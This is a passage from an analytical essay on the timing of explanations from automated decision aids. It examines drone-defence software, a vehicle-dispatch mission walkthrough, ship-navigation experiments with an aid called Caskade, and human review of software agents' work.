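Barber and colleagues apply it to a system that defends against small drones. For each drone, the software could list the actions the operator may take (level 1), the rules of engagement that allow or forbid them (level 2), and how the list will change as the drone moves (level 3). Operators can learn the rules in training, but not the path a particular drone will take. The existing software doesn't explain why an action is unavailable. It may also act on its own in some conditions, which can confuse operators who don't know what those conditions are, and a briefing beforehand may be the only way to explain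 this in time.

A proposed experiment, for which no results are reported, would compare six groups. One group would get explanations in training, briefing, execution and debriefing. Another would get none, and each of the other four would get them in all but one phase. The most informative comparison is between the group that gets explanations in every phase and the group that lacks them only during execution. If early explanation can replace live detail, those two groups should perform almost equally well.

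If briefings and debriefings teach the same things, this design will make both look dispensable, because dropping either one will make little difference. Testing groups that get explanations in only one phase would reveal the overlap. Barber and colleagues also point out that an experimenter can't remove some information, such as a vehicle's fuel level, without spoiling the task. They suggest varying mainly what people learn about the underlying algorithms.

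### One mission from briefing to debriefing

So far the rain mission has ended with the choice of a vehicle. Suppose it continues until the vehicle has searched the area, with a briefing before the mission and a debriefing after it, and that the Recommender never takes rain into account.

At the briefing, the operator has to decide which recommendations to check and how. Level 2 is the most useful, especially the list of conditions that the Recommender takes into account. An operator who notices that rain isn't on the list knows to look for it on the map. Level 1 supplies the goal and the 80% weight on time. Level 3 is a plan at this stage, showing roughly when a vehicle should arrive and what it will do if fuel runs low. The operator doesn't need live status yet because nothing has moved.

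At launch, the operator has 30 seconds to choose a vehicle. They need the proposed vehicle and route from level 1 and the arrival time from level 3. The general explanation of how the Recommender weighs conditions can stay in the briefing notes, but the operator still needs the level 2 list of conditions behind this particular recommendation, which no briefing can supply. A briefed operator can read that list faster because they know what should be on it.

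The operator sends vehicle 2, which should take 24 minutes. During routine monitoring, the operator decides whether to leave it alone, and can do so by comparing its position and fuel (level 1) with the projection made at launch (level 3). After 12 minutes it should be about halfway, and a faint marker on the route could show that point. The display can hide the reasoning while the vehicle keeps to the plan. This helps little if the operator is watching only one vehicle, and more if they are watching a dozen.

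After 15 minutes, a sensor reports a fuel leak and the software proposes landing at a nearby site, which the operator must approve or refuse. Level 1 should show the leak and the proposal. Level 3 should show how far the remaining fuel will take the vehicle and how long the operator has to decide. A few words of level 2 should explain why the software chose that site, since the operator has never seen this choice before. The full comparison with other sites can wait only if the vehicle can circle safely while the operator reads it. Designers can sometimes create reading time by giving the vehicle a safe holding action.

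The debriefing should cover all of level 2 and compare the level 3 projections with what happened, because the operator and the engineers have to decide what to change before the next mission. Live status now matters only as part of the record. That record should preserve the information available to the software at each moment, or reviewers may judge its choices by facts that arrived later.

### Explaining a ship-navigation aid before the task

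*Transparent systems, opaque results*, published in February 2025, reports two experiments with an aid called Caskade, which people learned about beforehand. Students steered a ship on a screen while another ship approached from the right. They knew that the navigation rule is generally to turn right and pass behind the other ship. After 16 seconds, Caskade recommended a turn or told them to stay on course, and they had 8 seconds to respond.

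Caskade gave each possible turn three penalties between 0 and 1, for passing too close, straying from the original course and breaking the navigation rules. It added them with equal weight and recommended the turn with the smaller total. The students' instructions covered the three factors but not the formula.

In the first experiment, 72 students worked through 40 scenarios. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them and was wrong in four. Everyone received the explanation, so the researchers compared the results with those of a 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues, whose version of Caskade ignored the navigation rules. The article gives two sets of figures for the 2020 study.

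| Share of advice that students followed | 2020 study, figures in the article's introduction | 2020 study, figures used in its comparison | First experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice overall | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Advice to turn left, against the rule | 63% | 48% | 61% |
| Advice to turn right | 89% | not given | 82% |
| Wrong advice | not given | 85% | 68% |

The researchers conclude that people followed the advice more, especially advice to turn left, because they knew Caskade had taken the rule into account. That conclusion depends on the 66% and 48% figures. The figures in the introduction show instead that overall compliance hardly changed and compliance with left-turn advice fell slightly.

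Even the larger gain wouldn't show that the explanation worked, because the algorithm changed along with the instructions. The new Caskade recommended breaking the rule only when the other two factors outweighed the penalty, and students saw a score after every scenario. They might have followed the new left-turn advice more readily even without an explanation. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to give the same algorithm to two groups and explain it to only one.

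Compliance with wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%, but students in the first experiment could barely tell right advice from wrong. They followed 72% of the correct turn advice, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.1. This estimate is rough because each student saw only four errors.

The effect on safety is also unclear. When Caskade's turn advice was correct, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 60.7 pixels, compared with 32.1 for those who didn't. The researchers first report that safety improved compared with the 2020 study, citing wider passing distances when students rejected the advice, but those trials can't show that following more advice made anyone safer. In the general discussion, the researchers instead say that passing distances were equivalent across the studies and that their prediction of better performance was not confirmed.

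### A confidence figure during the task

The second experiment had a proper control group. All 56 students learned the three factors beforehand, but only half saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation. The researchers made Caskade less reliable in scenarios where left and right turns led to similar passing distances, and lowered the confidence figure to match. The last column of the table averages both groups.

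| Turn scenarios | Confidence shown | Advice actually right | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence figure had no detectable effect. Students who saw it followed 75.3% of the turn advice, and those who didn't followed 72.2%. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the figure followed it more often on average (60.6% against 51.3%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p$ = 0.27). Passing distance on trials with correct advice and ratings of trust didn't differ reliably either. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by about three to one for overall compliance but only about two to one for compliance with wrong advice, so a modest effect on catching errors remains possible.

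The confidence figures may be part of the reason. They varied by at most 15 points, while Caskade's real accuracy varied by about 41. A student who saw 77% could not tell that Caskade was always right at that level.

Students followed less of Caskade's advice in the hard scenarios, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers suggest that students trusted Caskade less after learning from feedback that it often failed in these scenarios, or that they overrated their own judgement. If students could already sense which scenarios were hard, the figure gave them little new information.

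The two experiments don't show that explanation works better before the task than during it, because the timing and the content changed together. The instructions described how Caskade works in general, while the confidence figure concerned a single recommendation. To test timing, an experimenter would have to give the same list of factors to one group before the task and to another during it.

### Before or after a car acts

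A driver who has to take over a car within seconds has little time to take in an explanation. In the simulator experiment by Taylor and colleagues, both robots spoke only once the car had reached its limits, so the results don't show whether drivers would have done better if they had heard the reason a minute earlier or after the journey.

The type of manoeuvre also matters. A car can explain a planned lane change before making it, so a driver who objects can cancel it. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, it can explain only afterwards, though the driver can learn in advance what makes it brake.

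### Reviewing a software agent's work

People who delegate office work to software agents often leave checking until the end. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers did little live monitoring of their coding agents and relied more on later review.

In their own experiment, from September 2026, 20 regular users of AI agents watched replays of an agent doing tasks such as screening job applicants, then judged whether it had succeeded. The screen always showed the agent's progress during the run. In one condition, participants could also open a graph of the completed steps afterwards, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and rerun the steps. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

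This shows that an organised record can help after the work is done. The timing of the progress display was the same in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing process information later is better than seeing it earlier. Every task also contained an error, so someone who called every run a failure would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measures something like the correct rejection rate, but not how often people would reject good work.

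The benefit was larger for misrouted articles than for a wrong fact within a step, which a record of the steps does little to expose. When a faulty prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, the graph showed the misrouting, and correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six. When the agent accepted a fictional place as European, correct judgements rose only from two in six to three in six.

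### Where early and late explanations fall short

A briefing can describe known limits, but it can also mislead when something new goes wrong. Suppose the Recommender normally accounts for rain, as the briefing states, but its weather feed has failed. An operator who remembers the briefing has a reason not to check for rain, and may be worse off than one who knows nothing about the algorithm. Only the list of conditions for this particular mission would reveal the gap, so that list has to stay on the launch screen.

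Training can prepare people for some surprises. Holder and colleagues recommend training people on real data from the place where they will use the system, and letting them experience its failures before they depend on it. They observe that trainers often use data polished for a demonstration instead. However, the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggested that such practice may help only with the kinds of failure people have already experienced.

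Operators also forget what they learn in training. The ship-navigation sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so they did not test what an operator would remember a month later. Software updates create a similar problem, because even an operator who remembers the training perfectly may have learned an older version. A briefing just before each mission would refresh the operator's knowledge, but it would add to everything else the operator needs to hear then.

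Review has a different limit, which is that it can only prevent a mistake from being repeated. For example, if a fault affects one mission in 20 and the software will fly 100 more missions before anyone replaces it, about five of those missions will have the fault. If the review after the first one finds the cause, it can prevent the other four. That is valuable when a mistake wastes fuel, but it isn't enough when the first mistake shoots down a friendly aircraft.

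The middle course is to stop for approval partway through. Wu and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues on this trade-off for software agents. Frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, while waiting until the end lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to undo. This suggests stopping just before irreversible steps and showing the reasons for each one. People can wait until the review to check steps that are easy to undo.

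### Noticing that the phase has changed

A rule that ties detail to the mission phase works well when the start of each phase is easy to detect, as with takeoff and landing. An unexpected event is not in the plan, so the software first has to recognise that routine monitoring is over. The fuel leak was an easy case because a sensor reported it.

Rain that the software doesn't count is harder. Suppose the operator has accepted the wrong advice and sent vehicle 1. The software expects it to arrive in 20 minutes, but rain will make the journey last 28. If the rain slows the vehicle evenly along the route, then after $t$ minutes the vehicle has covered the distance that the plan allowed for $\frac{20}{28}t$ minutes. It is behind schedule by

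$$t - \frac{20}{28}\,t = \frac{2}{7}\,t \text{ minutes}$$

If the software declares an unexpected event when vehicle 1 is two minutes behind schedule, it will do so seven minutes after launch. Vehicle 2 needs 24 minutes, so if it set off then, it would arrive 31 minutes after the original launch, three minutes later than vehicle 1. Switching saves time only during the first four minutes, when vehicle 1 is little more than a minute behind.

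The designer could lower the tolerance to one minute, which would trigger the alarm after three and a half minutes and leave the operator about 30 seconds to decide. But ordinary gusts and detours could make many vehicles a minute late, and each false alarm would replace the monitoring screen with an emergency one.

Until the alarm comes, the screen stays in its routine form and hides the reasoning, just when the operator most needs to question it. If the operator hears about the rain before the alarm, perhaps from a colleague on the radio, a button for declaring an unexpected event would help. Pressing it should bring up the conditions used in the original calculation and the latest time at which switching vehicles would still help.
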